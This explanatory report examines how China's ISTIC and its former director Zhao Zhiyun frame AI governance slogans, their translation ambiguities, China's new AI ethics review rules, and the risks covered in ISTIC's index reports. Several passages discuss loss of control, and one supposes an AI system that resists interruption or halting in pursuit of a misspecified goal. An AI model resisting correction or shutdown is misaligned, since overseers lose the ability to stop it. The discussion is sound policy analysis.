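# How Zhao Zhiyun and ISTIC's reports frame AI safety, ethics and "people-centered" governance

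## Who is Zhao Zhiyun, and what does ISTIC publish on AI?

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC, 中国科学技术信息研究所) is a state institute that collects and analyzes information on science and technology. It also publishes surveys and rankings of AI. ISTIC and Peking University produce the best known of these, the Global AI Innovation Index, which compares countries each year. Zhao Zhiyun (赵志耘) directed ISTIC when several of these texts came out, and presented them to the press. Zhao also headed an AI research center at ISTIC's parent ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology.

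Chinese officials use a fairly fixed set of phrases to discuss AI. They say that AI should be "people-centered" and "for good", that its governance should be "agile", and that the technology should be "controllable". Foreign readers can easily read these phrases as a promise of AI safety in the sense AI laboratories mean, or dismiss them as ceremony. Which reading is right depends a good deal on who is speaking, in what kind of document, and for whom. ISTIC is an information institute, and that role shapes what it publishes.

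### An information institute inside a ministry

ISTIC dates from 1956. *Affiliated Agencies*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, lists it among the ministry's own bodies, alongside the office for the national science awards, the national center for science and technology evaluation and the center that runs China's part in the ITER fusion project. ISTIC marked its fiftieth anniversary in the Great Hall of the People, where the minister, Xu Guanhua, gave a speech and two vice ministers attended, according to the ministry's *MOST Celebrates the Founding of China's S&T Information Undertaking* (2006).

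The Chinese term for ISTIC's work, *qingbao* (情报), can mean either "information" or "intelligence", and English accounts use both. Analysts mostly read what other countries and companies publish and tell the government what it means for China. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies security and new technology, traces the legal basis of this monitoring to statutes from 1958. It puts the number of people in the national system at about 100,000, counting collectors, analysts and field operatives, and argues that China's leaders rely on their work for national decisions. It also says the system supported the development of China's nuclear weapons. These claims are about the whole system, not ISTIC in particular, but they explain why a ministry would keep such an institute and why officials might listen to its director.

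According to Wuhan University's *A Reflection on the Scientific and Technological Information Work* (2021), Zhao told students in May 2021 that the purpose of information work had never changed: to be "ears and eyes, top soldiers and staff officers". Zhao said that analysts identify key technologies and advise on strategy for the central government. For ministries and local governments, they study technologies that foreign suppliers could cut off, such as chips, and give early warning of disruptive ones. In Zhao's view, companies need the service even more than government departments do, because core technology is their lifeblood. "Early warning" here means warning that a technology may upset the existing order of industries and countries. In the university's summary, Zhao did not apply the term to the danger that a technology might harm its users or escape their control.

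ISTIC's staff have the skills one would expect of an information institute, which are far from those needed to test AI models for dangerous behavior. STM's *Yao Changqing*, a profile from the international association of scientific publishers, describes a deputy director of ISTIC who works on the methods of technical intelligence, heads a professional committee on knowledge organization, and directs a digital publishing laboratory under the state press administration.

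ISTIC can only advise, unlike the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, which can order a company to suspend a chatbot. For its index, ISTIC counts papers, patents, companies, models and computing capacity. It doesn't run models, try to make them misbehave and publish the results, as a safety laboratory would. It is more like an independent think tank, which also writes reports for people in power but chooses its own questions and can publicly tell a ministry that it is wrong. ISTIC doesn't have that independence because it is part of the ministry it would have to contradict.

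ISTIC's staff do publish unwelcome facts. When ISTIC launched the 2022 edition of the index, Zhao said that China trailed the United States on most indicators and that there was "still huge room for improvement in innovative scale and quality", according to China Daily's *Event showcases nation's leading role, breakthroughs in artificial intelligence* (2023). Three years later Li Xiuquan, who heads an ISTIC research center on key technologies, named weak points in basic innovation and high-performance computing. But admitting that China is behind helps the ministry argue for more effort, so it is poor evidence that ISTIC would be equally frank about a hazard in Chinese models or a gap in Chinese rules. Staff may also worry about dangers that ISTIC's texts don't mention, and report them through channels that the public never sees.

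### Zhao's posts

Dated sources cover a little over two years of Zhao's career. In May 2021, according to Wuhan University, Zhao was Communist Party secretary and director of ISTIC, and director of the ministry's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Research Center (科技部新一代人工智能发展研究中心). "New generation" is the Chinese government's standard label for present-day AI and appears in the title of its 2017 national plan. *人工智能大模型蓬勃发展* (谷, 2023), a report for the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, still named Zhao as director of both the institute and the center at the end of May 2023. In July 2023, *China Daily* quoted Zhao as the institute's director-general. Searches found no later dated source that shows Zhao in either post, and no curriculum vitae, so Zhao's training and earlier jobs remain unconfirmed.

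*《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), an article in the ministry-linked newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that ISTIC's Party secretary, Huang Qi (黄琦), introduced the new edition of the index in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. The article mentions neither Zhao nor any director. Huang's title shows that Zhao no longer holds the Party post of 2021, but Zhao could still be director, because the two offices are separate in a Chinese state institute. One person can hold both, as Zhao did. Zhao may also have retired, moved or been absent that day. Zhao was director from at least May 2021 to at least July 2023, and Zhao's current position is unknown.

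ISTIC and the ministry's center jointly issued the 2023 survey of large models, and Zhao headed both. When Zhao spoke at its launch, listeners could not tell whether Zhao had chosen a given phrase as head of the research institute or as head of the ministry center.

### The texts

The oldest items on the list are two reports on the development of China's new-generation AI, for 2019 and 2020, which belong to the work of the ministry's center. The search found neither text, nor a dated account of either launch, so this section can't name their co-authors or describe their contents. They are easy to confuse with a 2019 report on China's new-generation AI *industry*, which came from the Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies (中国新一代人工智能发展战略研究院), a different body with an almost identical name. *我国人工智能经济将迎来黄金发展期*, an article from 环球网, covered that report,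 in which researchers counted 745 Chinese AI companies, a little over a fifth of the world total. Because the report came from a different body, its content on ethics or governance is not evidence about ISTIC or Zhao.

The 2023 *Research Report on the Map of China's Large AI Models* (中国人工智能大模型地图研究报告) is an inventory of large models, which are systems trained on vast amounts of data that can serve many purposes, like the models behind chatbots. Using public information, the report counts 79 large models released in China, with development under way in 14 provinces, mostly in Beijing and Guangdong. It sorts the models by field and by the kind of organization behind them, and describes how businesses were starting to use them. The report came out at a session on large models at the Zhongguancun Forum, a yearly technology conference in Beijing, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. According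 to 谷, Zhao spoke there of a new global wave of AI development and of the foundations that earlier Chinese planning had laid for it.

The Global AI Innovation Index, which ISTIC publishes regularly, compares countries and shows where each is strong or weak. The 2026 edition scores 46 countries on 41 indicators grouped under five headings: basic support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and applications, and international cooperation. Safety is not one of the five headings, but the edition includes a discussion of global trends that touches on governance and AI-driven cyberattacks.

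Up to 2024 ISTIC named the index after the year it measured, and from 2025 after the year of publication. Liu (2024), in *China Is No. 2 for Global AI Innovation for Fourth Straight Year*, an article for the business news service Yicai, reported the launch of the "2023" index in July 2024. One year later 郜 (2025) reported the launch of the "2025" index, which holds the scores for 2024, so no edition is missing in between. The scores are consistent with this change in naming, since the 22-point gap between the United States and China in Liu's article is the one that 郜 gives for 2023.

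Huang said in 2026 that ISTIC and Peking University had done the study for seven years running and had launched it at the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai, for six. That puts the first edition in 2020, at another venue, and the first Shanghai launch in 2021. Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026) confirms that both institutions compiled the latest edition. China Daily named only ISTIC for the 2022 edition, but Huang's count includes Peking University for that year too.

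| Launch | Text | Compilers | Place | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2020 editions, launch dates not found | Reports on China's new-generation AI development | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None found |
| 2020 | First Global AI Innovation Index | ISTIC, Peking University | Not confirmed | Worked out from 刘 |
| 2021 and 2022 | Second and third index | ISTIC, Peking University | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Worked out from 刘 |
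| May 28, 2023 | Map of China's large AI models | ISTIC, the ministry's AI center, other research institutions | Zhongguancun Forum, Beijing | 谷 |
| July 2023 | Index, "2022" edition | ISTIC, Peking University | World AI Conference, Shanghai | China Daily |
| July 4, 2024 | Index, "2023" edition | ISTIC, Peking University | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Liu |
| July 26, 2025 | Index, "2025" edition | ISTIC, Peking University | World AI Conference, Shanghai | 郜 |
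| July 17, 2026 | Index, "2026" edition | ISTIC, Peking University | World AI Conference, Shanghai | 刘 |

### How much of this is in Zhao's own words

Searches found no signed article, interview or complete speech by Zhao on AI that is available in full. Some probably exist, since it would be surprising if the director of a state institute had signed nothing on the subject in those years. The searches did find a direct quotation and a paraphrase in China Daily, a longer paraphrase by 谷, and Wuhan University's summary of a talk in which AI was part of the background. They did not find the full ISTIC reports either, so this report relies on press accounts for the map and every edition of the index.

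Press coverage of a report's launch is a biased source for studying the report's language on risk. A reporter with a few hundred words will include the ranking, the gap with the United States and a striking number, and leave out any chapter on governance. A phrase missing from the coverage may therefore well be in the report. A reporter may just as easily add a stock phrase of state policy that no one at ISTIC used.

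The outlets are not independent either. Xinhua and China Daily belong to the state and *People's Daily* to the Party. *Science and Technology Daily*, which carried the fullest account of the 2026 index, is even closer to ISTIC. *Leadership* (2022), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, lists the newspaper's president as a member of the Party group that leads the ministry. When the newspaper covers ISTIC, one part of the ministry is writing about another. Its coverage is therefore a good guide to what the institute wanted the public to hear, but it is unlikely to include criticism of the index or any doubts the compilers had but left out.

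### Ethics, safety, security, frontier risk, loss of control

People often use these five terms interchangeably, but the first can appear throughout a text that never mentions the last.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to read scans. Ethics covers whether the doctors should tell patients about it and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. It is a safety failure if the model misses a tumor through error, and a security failure if an intruder alters the results. Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and the word also covers threats to the state. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may therefore be concerned about faulty software, hackers or political stability, and readers can tell which only from the context.

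Frontier risk concerns different systems, the most capable general-purpose models, and the severe harm they might do. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon, or from the model's own behavior. The extreme case of the latter is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Elon Musk gave a popular version of this idea by video link at the 2023 Shanghai conference where ISTIC launched its "2022" index. China Daily reported that he wanted regulatory oversight for risks such as a superintelligence that outsmarts humans.

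The categories overlap, but a risk that belongs to one does not necessarily belong to the others. A criminal who uses a leading model to break into a bank has created a security problem and perhaps a frontier risk, but not a loss of control, because the model is doing what the criminal wants. The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), is also ambiguous. It can mean that people can direct and stop a system, but in the common four-character phrase 自主可控 it means that the technology does not depend on foreign suppliers.

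## What do "people-centered", "AI for good", "agile governance" and "controllable" mean?

Most of this vocabulary appears in two short documents by the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会), the *Governance Principles* of June 2019 and the *Ethical Norms* of September 2021. Later officials and scholars keep referring to them. According to the Chinese text of the principles, the office that carries out China's 2017 AI plan set up the committee. The Ministry of Science and Technology, ISTIC's parent, posted the norms on its website.

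The 2019 document sets out eight principles for everyone involved in developing AI: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. The 2021 document has 25 articles and sets separate duties for officials, researchers, suppliers and users.

Searches found no dated use of any of the four phrases by Zhao. The best evidence from ISTIC is *Beijing set to tap AI potential, reduce risks* (Xu, 2024), an English-language opinion article that Xu Feng, director of its Policy and Strategy Research Center, wrote for China Daily in November 2024. The article uses "people-centered", "AI for good" and "agile", and cites both of the committee's documents. As one director's signed article, it carries less weight than a report by the institute would.

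### People-centered (以人为本)

The Chinese phrase translated as "people-centered" literally means "to take people as the root". It is older than AI policy. Hu Jintao's leadership used it as a general motto in the 2000s. The 2019 principles don't use the phrase, but they include the idea that AI should increase the common well-being of humanity and conform to human values.

The committee added the phrase "people-centered" in 2021, in article 3 of the norms. There it means respecting human rights and people's fundamental interests, and following the ethics of the country or region. The next sentence gives priority to the public interest, so "people-centered" is only partly a promise about individual rights. Later articles give individuals some protection. Suppliers must tell users when a product uses AI, and article 7 forbids officials to infringe people's lawful rights by misusing their powers.

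Some Chinese scholars connect the phrase with product safety. Zhang Hui, Zeng Xiong and Liu Peng (2023), writing in the journal of China's natural science foundation, conclude from it that, at a minimum, AI must not seriously harm life, health or property. They compare AI with a new drug, which regulators approve only after clinical trials.

The phrase entered diplomacy in October 2023, when Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative. The list of proposals in its Chinese text begins with "people-centered". The initiative, which is addressed to states, adds this slogan to wording taken almost unchanged from the first of the 2019 principles. That wording makes human well-being the goal, and the security of society and respect for human rights and interests the precondition. A year later, a Chinese standards committee promoted a "people-centered approach" in its safety framework,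 according to AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy.

Xu, at ISTIC, took the phrase "People-Centered and AI-for-Good" from the theme of that year's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Xu's examples are learning tools for students in remote areas, robots that help the elderly, and drones for disaster relief, which are all good uses of AI rather than restrictions on it.

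### AI for good (智能向善)

The Chinese phrase for "AI for good" literally means "intelligence toward the good". A related, broader phrase is "science and technology for good" (科技向善), which *Building "AI for Good" Community with Shared Future* (Zhu and Chen, 2022) connects with a March 2022 government opinion on the ethics of science. Zhu and Chen, both researchers at Tsinghua University, were already using "AI for good" as policy language in August 2022, more than a year before the initiative.

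According to the initiative, the phrase means that countries should obey the applicable international law and work together to keep terrorists, extremists and organized criminals from misusing AI. Countries, especially the major powers, should also be cautious about military AI. These demands are on governments and concern what people use AI for. The clause doesn't explain how developers should test a model or address systems that behave in ways nobody intended, although the initiative elsewhere calls for AI to become safer and more controllable.

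China issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, at the conference where ISTIC launched that year's index. The plan combines "people-centered" and "AI for good" in one phrase, 向善为民 ("toward good and for the people"), and lists "safe and controllable" as a separate principle. Xi changed the wording again in his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, placing 以人为本 ("people-centered") next to 向上向善, officially translated as "for the positive and for good".

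Yicai's one-paragraph account of ISTIC's 2026 index, launched at the same conference on the same day, contains none of the four phrases. It says only that global governance is urgently needed and that China is promoting it.

### Agile governance (敏捷治理)

Agile (敏捷, "quick" or "nimble") governance is the last of the 2019 principles. Under it, officials should respect the way AI develops and promote innovation and orderly growth, while finding and dealing with risks promptly. They should also keep improving their methods and apply the principles throughout a product's life. Speed matters because a rule written for one generation of systems may not suit the next.

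A related policy, "inclusive and prudent" regulation, had already gained legal force in January 2020 as part of a State Council regulation on the business environment. Officials must leave new technologies enough room to grow while ensuring quality and safety, and may neither simply ban them nor leave them unregulated. Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu (2021), who cite this policy in a Chinese Academy of Sciences journal, want AI governance to begin with soft law, such as ethical guidelines, because the technology changes faster than regulation can.

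The agile governance principle ends with the document's most important sentence for frontier risk, which calls for continuous research and forecasting on the potential risks of future "more advanced AI" (更高级人工智能), so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. This was farsighted for a government-appointed committee in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. But the sentence calls only for study. It doesn't specify who should do the work, what level of capability would require special care, or what should happen if researchers find a serious danger.

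The 2021 norms were meant to put the principles into practice in more detail, but they contain no equivalent of this sentence. Under Article 5, on agile governance, officials should understand both the potential and the limits of AI, stay realistic and avoid chasing quick results. Under Article 8, they should assess and monitor potential risks and build a warning system, but there is no mention of more advanced AI. Under Article 3, everyone should avoid underestimating or exaggerating ethical risks.

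Xu's version of agile governance is close to the official one. Xu says the government should anticipate risks "while avoiding overregulation that could stifle innovation". Xu first proposes better unemployment benefits and retraining for workers, then common evaluation systems and technical standards for large models. This agenda is wider than that of the 2019 principle, and most of it is social policy.

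### Controllable (可控) and the right to stop a system

可控 literally means "can be controlled". It usually appears with 安全, either in the four-character phrase 安全可控 or in the longer series 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe or secure, reliable, controllable"). Zhang Zhaoxiang and colleagues trace the longer series to Xi's remarks at a Politburo study session in 2018, so the committee was following Xi here.

Under the 2019 principle headed 安全可控, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and people should gradually become able to audit, supervise, trace and trust them. The goals also include robustness, resistance to interference, and the capacity to assess and manage AI's 安全. Here "controllable" plainly refers to human oversight. The difficulty is that developers should "continuously improve" and "gradually achieve" these qualities, with no deadline or minimum. A company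 whose engineers cannot explain why their model refuses some requests and grants others could claim to comply, as long as its explanations were getting better.

The 2021 norms go further by giving humans the right, under article 3, to decide whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. This is meant to ensure that AI "always" remains under human control.

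The right's practical meaning is less clear. It belongs to "humans" (人类), but the article does not specify whether that means the user, the company or the state, whose interests can conflict. A passenger could reasonably claim the right to halt a self-driving car, but a chatbot user could hardly claim the right to switch it off for everyone else. The article lists the right alongside consumer choices: declining a service or leaving a conversation. Article 17 comes closer to an operating duty by requiring suppliers to prepare emergency mechanisms, monitor their systems and be ready to help the relevant parties intervene lawfully. The norms do not require developers to show that a system could be halted if it resisted or had copied itself elsewhere.

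In a July 2026 speech, Xi repeated verbatim the clause about AI always remaining under human control, after calling for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning, emergency response and the prevention of abuse. Near the end, Xi went beyond the committee's language and said that as AI advances faster, measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控) must keep up, but did not define loss of control or name a measure. Still, the term's use by China's leader in a major speech on AI makes it harder to argue that the subject is politically off limits for a state institute. Searches found no dated ISTIC text that uses the set phrase "safe and controllable", though Xu writes of new challenges of "accountability and control".

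### Two ambiguous words, and what English does to them

A sentence from Xi's 2018 remarks shows the ambiguity of 安全 (*anquan*). As Zhang Zhaoxiang and colleagues report it, Xi said China should protect the people's interests and national *anquan*, and ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. In "national *anquan*" the word must mean security, but any of its senses would fit the second use. A Chinese official can leave the meaning open, but a translator has to choose, and the choice affects what an English reader thinks the speaker has promised.

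Two English versions of the 2019 principles appeared on the day of publication. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, mostly uses both "secure" and "safe", as in "secure/safe and controllable". The National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which China Daily's website carried, uses "safety". It also includes material that is not in the Chinese, such as a reference to the UN's sustainable development goals and a demand that governance be "adaptive and inclusive".

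| Chinese | Source | One English version | Another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全评估 | 2019 principles | "security assessment" (DigiChina) | "safety assessment" (National Governance Committee) |
| 社会安全 | 2019 principles | "societal security" (DigiChina) | "social security" (National Governance Committee) |
| 发展和安全并重 | 2023 initiative, 2026 speech | "equal emphasis on development and security" (official, 2023) | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" (official, 2026) |

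Whether 安全评估 is translated as "safety assessment" or "security assessment" affects how readers understand it. An AI researcher who reads "safety assessment" may picture tests of whether a model can help build a weapon or deceive its operators. Chinese regulation already uses the term in a political sense. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, services that recommend content must undergo a 安全评估 if their algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilize society. The 2019 principle may have meant something broader, but the English "safety assessment" doesn't convey this political sense.

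The last row of the table shows that even official translators changed the promise. The Chinese phrase gives development and *anquan* equal weight. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, keeps that balance in English. The English version of the 2026 speech treats development only as the context and emphasizes safety and security. Someone who read only the English could conclude that China had become more cautious between 2023 and 2026, even though the Chinese phrase had not changed.

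可控 ("controllable") can refer to human oversight of a model or to independence from foreign suppliers. An engineer who reads 大模型必须可控, "large models must be controllable", would probably think of supervision and an off switch. A procurement official might think of 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") and ask whether the chips come from China. A model can meet either goal without the other. One trained on Chinese chips with Chinese software could be independent of every foreign supplier and still ignore its operators' instructions, and one built on American chips could be easy to correct.

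Zhang Hui and colleagues use both senses of "controllable" in the same section of their paper. They want algorithms to run in a way that is 安全可控, and core hardware and software to be 自主可控, with domestic products gradually replacing foreign ones to break developed countries' technological monopoly. The title of a research series on AI in a Chinese engineering journal joins 安全 to 自主可控. The series includes a paper on the ethical supervision of AI by Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021). If a translator shortened the series title to "safe and controllable AI", English readers would miss the part about foreign suppliers.

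English translations differ on the human right to stop an AI system. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) gives humans a right to "terminate" the system's operations, while the translation by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian research group, uses "suspend". "Suspend" is closer to the Chinese verb 中止, to break off something under way, which lawyers distinguish from its homophone 终止, to end something for good. A right to pause a system is weaker than a right to shut it down permanently, although an operator facing an emergency first needs to be able to pause it.

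### Do the phrases bind anyone?

The obvious objection to such general language is that it commits nobody to anything. CSET noted that the 2021 norms do not specify an enforcement mechanism or mention punishments. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the principles as "aspirational". Among Chinese scholars, Zhang Hui and colleagues concede that ethical norms lack coercive force, though they consider them the easiest tool for steering the design of technology. An essay in a South China Normal University journal defends using "people-centered" to promote "AI for good", but more as a reflection on civilization than as a practical method.

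The Montreal institute, however, predicted in its commentary that the norms' requirements on human control would be "extremely burdensome" for companies. They would be burdensome only if someone enforced them, and in 2021 nobody had said who would be responsible for enforcement.

But the government has since turned the language into procedure. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) lists a general policy on the ethics of science and technology in 2022, trial rules for ethics reviews in 2023, and rules specifically for AI on April 3, 2026, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of the draft, shows that the drafters cited a statute, the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, as part of their authority.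 Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the rules a "guideline", which makes them sound softer than they are. The Chinese title calls them 办法, "measures", a common name for rules that ministries issue.

According to Xinhua, reviewers should focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness. These are three of the six basic requirements in the 2021 norms, under almost the same names. This is the best evidence that the slogans had a practical effect, since a committee now has to consider whether a project is "controllable" before it goes ahead. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), called the rules an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing ethics system.

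According to China Electronics News, the most sensitive projects go through two reviews. The organization first has its own ethics committee or a hired service center examine the project. It then applies for a second review by outside experts. A ministry or local government appoints these experts, who must answer within 30 days. The committee considers their opinion, makes the final decision, and normally checks the project again at least every six months. A major change in the ethical risk starts the process over.

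Three kinds of project need the second review: systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health; models and applications that can mobilize public opinion or guide social consciousness; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. The last category is closest to the old concern with control. The rules also encourage universities and companies to write ethics standards, and offer smaller firms help with compliance.

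The objection is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2021, but it still applies because the organization that wants to build the system makes both the first and the final judgment. The program is also new. The ministry started it in May 2026 with a pilot in selected provinces, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. A powerful general-purpose model might need expert review because it can influence opinion. The risk of its developers losing control of it probably wouldn't require such a review, unless they meant it to make decisions on its own in a hospital, a factory or some other dangerous place.

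Some of the firmest duties come from ordinary internet regulation, which does not depend on the slogans. Since March 2022, according to Han Kun's overview, services that recommend content have had to let users turn off personalized recommendations. Anyone with a Chinese video app can check whether the company has complied with this rule, but cannot check the right to halt an AI system in the same way.

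## Which AI risks do ISTIC's reports discuss, and is loss of control among them?

Press accounts of ISTIC's reports contain one clear passage on risk, in coverage of the 2026 index, about cyberattacks and the rapid growth of frontier models. The rest of the coverage is about growth, rankings and the gap between China and the United States. None of the accounts mentions loss of control. Li Xiuquan, now at ISTIC, wrote about it in 2017 while at a different institute.

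Most of the risks these texts might raise fall under five headings: ethics and fairness, privacy and data, industrial or supply-chain security, misuse and cyberattack, and loss of control. A passage's heading depends on the harm it concerns, since the word *anquan* alone can mean either "safety" or "security".

### The 2023 map of large models

What the 2019 and 2020 reports said on governance is unknown, so the evidence starts with the 2023 map.

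The map's 79 models are those with more than a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), according to China Daily's *中国人工智能大模型呈现蓬勃发展态势* (2023), a bilingual news story. That threshold was low, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters three years earlier. The count therefore shows that Chinese developers were busy, but it reveals very little about how many of them could build a model capable of severe harm. Beijing had 38 of the models and Guangdong 20, and developers had released more than half of the 79 as open source.

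At the launch, Zhao said that development was "booming" and that China and the United States together accounted for over 80 percent of the world's large models. Zhao also said that China still had to catch up with the United States, that it had few models for computer vision and speech, and that universities and companies did too little joint research.

Zhao's one reported remark on governance differs between the Chinese and English versions. In the Chinese, China should pool its research resources, speed up basic research and innovation, and take an active part in global AI governance, all to promote the "orderly development" of large models. In the English, planning and innovation are how China takes part in governance. Zhao presumably spoke Chinese, although China Daily may have translated the Chinese version from its own English. Either way, Zhao treated governance as a way to help the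 models develop. Zhao named no harm, so the remark fits none of the five headings.

"Orderly development" recalls the 2019 agile governance principle, in which the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee paired orderly development with dealing promptly with risks. Zhao's remark, as China Daily printed it, mentions orderly development but not dealing promptly with risks.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, is the only person in the story who talks about risk. He warned that foreign companies might shut off the open-source technology that Chinese firms build on. This is a typical supply-chain worry, but a hasty reader could attribute it to ISTIC because it appears a few paragraphs below Zhao's remarks.

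谷, writing for *People's Daily*, described two commercial routes in the map. Some developers were building general platforms, which were spreading from office work and daily life into medicine, industry and education. Others were building specialized models for biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and weather. The biopharmaceutical models would probably concern a safety researcher, since a model that helps design medicines may also help design toxins. 谷 mentions them only as a sign of commercial progress, though the full map may treat them differently.

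### The index up to 2025

The index scores every country, and the coverage concentrates on two. Li Qian's *China close behind US in Global AI Innovation Index* reported the scores from the 2020 edition, which compared the United States with 45 other countries. The later figures come from 郜 and 刘.

| Year measured | United States | China | Gap | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 66.31 | 50.6 | 15.71 | Li Qian |
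| 2023 | Not given | Not given | 22.02 | 郜 |
| 2024 | 77.97 | 58.01 | 19.96 | 郜 |
| 2025 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 17.95 | 刘 |

Recent coverage stresses that the gap has been closing since 2023, but it was even smaller in 2020. ISTIC may have changed its indicators in between, which would mean the 2020 figure can't be compared with the later ones. None of the accounts explains the difference.

For the 2025 edition, 郜 reports four trends. Fewer organizations produce most of the innovation in large models, while performance gaps between models have narrowed sharply. Infrastructure has become a priority, and the world needs to build capacity together. Venture capital is returning to AI. Open-source development is flourishing, developing countries are joining in, and China is an important contributor.

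Two of these trends, concentration and open source, are also relevant to risk. If a few companies build the strongest models, they also make most of the decisions about testing them. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. 郜 presents concentration as a fact about the market and open source as an achievement. The weaknesses described in the article are in high-value patents and venture investment, where China still trails the United States.

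郜's article therefore contains nothing that falls under misuse or loss of control. This is weak evidence about the 2025 report itself, because news coverage can leave out risks that a report discusses. Xinhua's English story on the 2026 index mentions only an "urgent demand" for global AI governance, and its Chinese story is no more specific. Only 刘's longer article shows that the 2026 edition mentions cyberattacks.

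### The 2026 passage on frontier models

刘 lists four global trends from the 2026 report and then discusses them in order: competition in new fields of AI, infrastructure and its energy supply, the changing industry, and governance. The passage on risk is in the discussion of governance. It is not in quotation marks, so some of the wording may be 刘's own, but its place in the article suggests that the substance comes from ISTIC.

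According to the passage, the capabilities of frontier models are "racing ahead" (狂奔) and adding to worries that risks will "spill over" (外溢). Its evidence is that AI-driven cyberattacks rose by 89 percent in 2025. International cooperation on governance still faces challenges, and China is responding by supplying more AI "public goods" to other countries and by promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization. In the past three years, China has also led or joined the drafting of more than a quarter of international AI standards.

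The first sentence is the closest any of the accounts comes to discussing frontier risk. It links danger to the growing capability of the leading models, whereas a more routine text would have linked it to careless users or bad data. 狂奔, literally a headlong run, is also a strong word for an institute that usually writes about how fast China is advancing. But 外溢 (spillover) is vague, since risks could spill from laboratories into society, from one industry into another, or across borders, and 刘's article doesn't indicate which ISTIC means. The risks could include loss of control, though nothing in the passage points to it.

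The cyberattack figure concerns misuse, so even a very large increase would not show whether developers can still direct or stop their systems. The figure is also hard to interpret because the article doesn't give its source, the number of attacks, or a definition of "AI-driven". A rise of 89 percent could mean an increase from 100 attacks to 189, or from 10,000 to 18,900. Attackers may have used AI more often, or investigators may have become better at recognizing it.

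The passage starts with a danger from frontier models and ends with China's contribution to international cooperation, without addressing that danger. Standards can reduce the harm from cyberattacks if they make software harder to break into or models harder to misuse, but China's share in drafting them shows only how active its experts are. The article doesn't identify the standards, and many may have nothing to do with security. The passage also doesn't propose tests before release, limits on what a model may do, or a way for countries to warn one another about attacks.

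The article also touches on the remaining headings. Besides the weak points in innovation and computing, Li Xiuquan mentions that the United States has pulled further ahead in AI venture capital. Data centers worldwide are forecast to use about 18 percent more electricity each year from 2023 to 2026, although China's grid has comparatively ample capacity. These problems concern industrial strength rather than supply-chain security, because Liu's account does not discuss foreign governments cutting off chips.

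The account also shows some concern with fairness between countries. Developing countries are catching up with rich ones in large models and advanced degree programs, which 刘 describes as early progress in closing the gap between North and South. The account does not cover personal data or models that treat women or minorities unfairly.

### Superintelligence in a paper from 2017

Loss of control is a familiar subject to at least one person at ISTIC. Li Xiuquan (2017) gave it its own subsection in *人工智能应用中的安全、隐私和伦理挑战及应对思考*, a two-page article in a Chinese science journal. Li was then an associate researcher at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development. The Ministry of Science and Technology funded the work, partly through a project to draft a plan for "China's AI 2.0".

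Li divides safety problems into three groups. In the first, people misuse AI. Hackers could write attack software that learns, imitates a computer system's ordinary users and keeps changing its methods to stay inside as long as possible. Others could tailor what each person reads online to steer public opinion. The second group is defects in technology or management, such as models whose decisions nobody can explain, badly designed robots, and driverless cars that intruders can take over.

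The third is superintelligence. Li asks readers to suppose that AI systems could evolve by themselves and perhaps develop human-like self-awareness. Such systems might threaten humanity's dominant position or even its survival. Li cites the worries of Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and admits that nobody knows whether superintelligence will arrive. Li still argues that people should think about the risks in advance, because if the breakthrough comes before they have prepared, the danger could come with it.

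This is an early version of the idea of loss of control. Li links the danger to self-evolution and self-awareness, but a system does not need to be self-aware to become uncontrollable. It could pursue a badly specified goal and resist interruption because stopping would prevent it from finishing.

The middle of the article covers privacy and ethics. Companies can combine browsing records, chats and purchases into a profile of a person's habits, and cloud storage exposes private data to attack. Its ethical questions include whether a car that cannot stop should hit three pedestrians or swerve into one, and whether machines have the right to make decisions in courts and hospitals. Li also recalls a foreign chatbot that picked up racist language within a day of going online, and suggests that people who use such systems may need to take responsibility for them, much like guardians.

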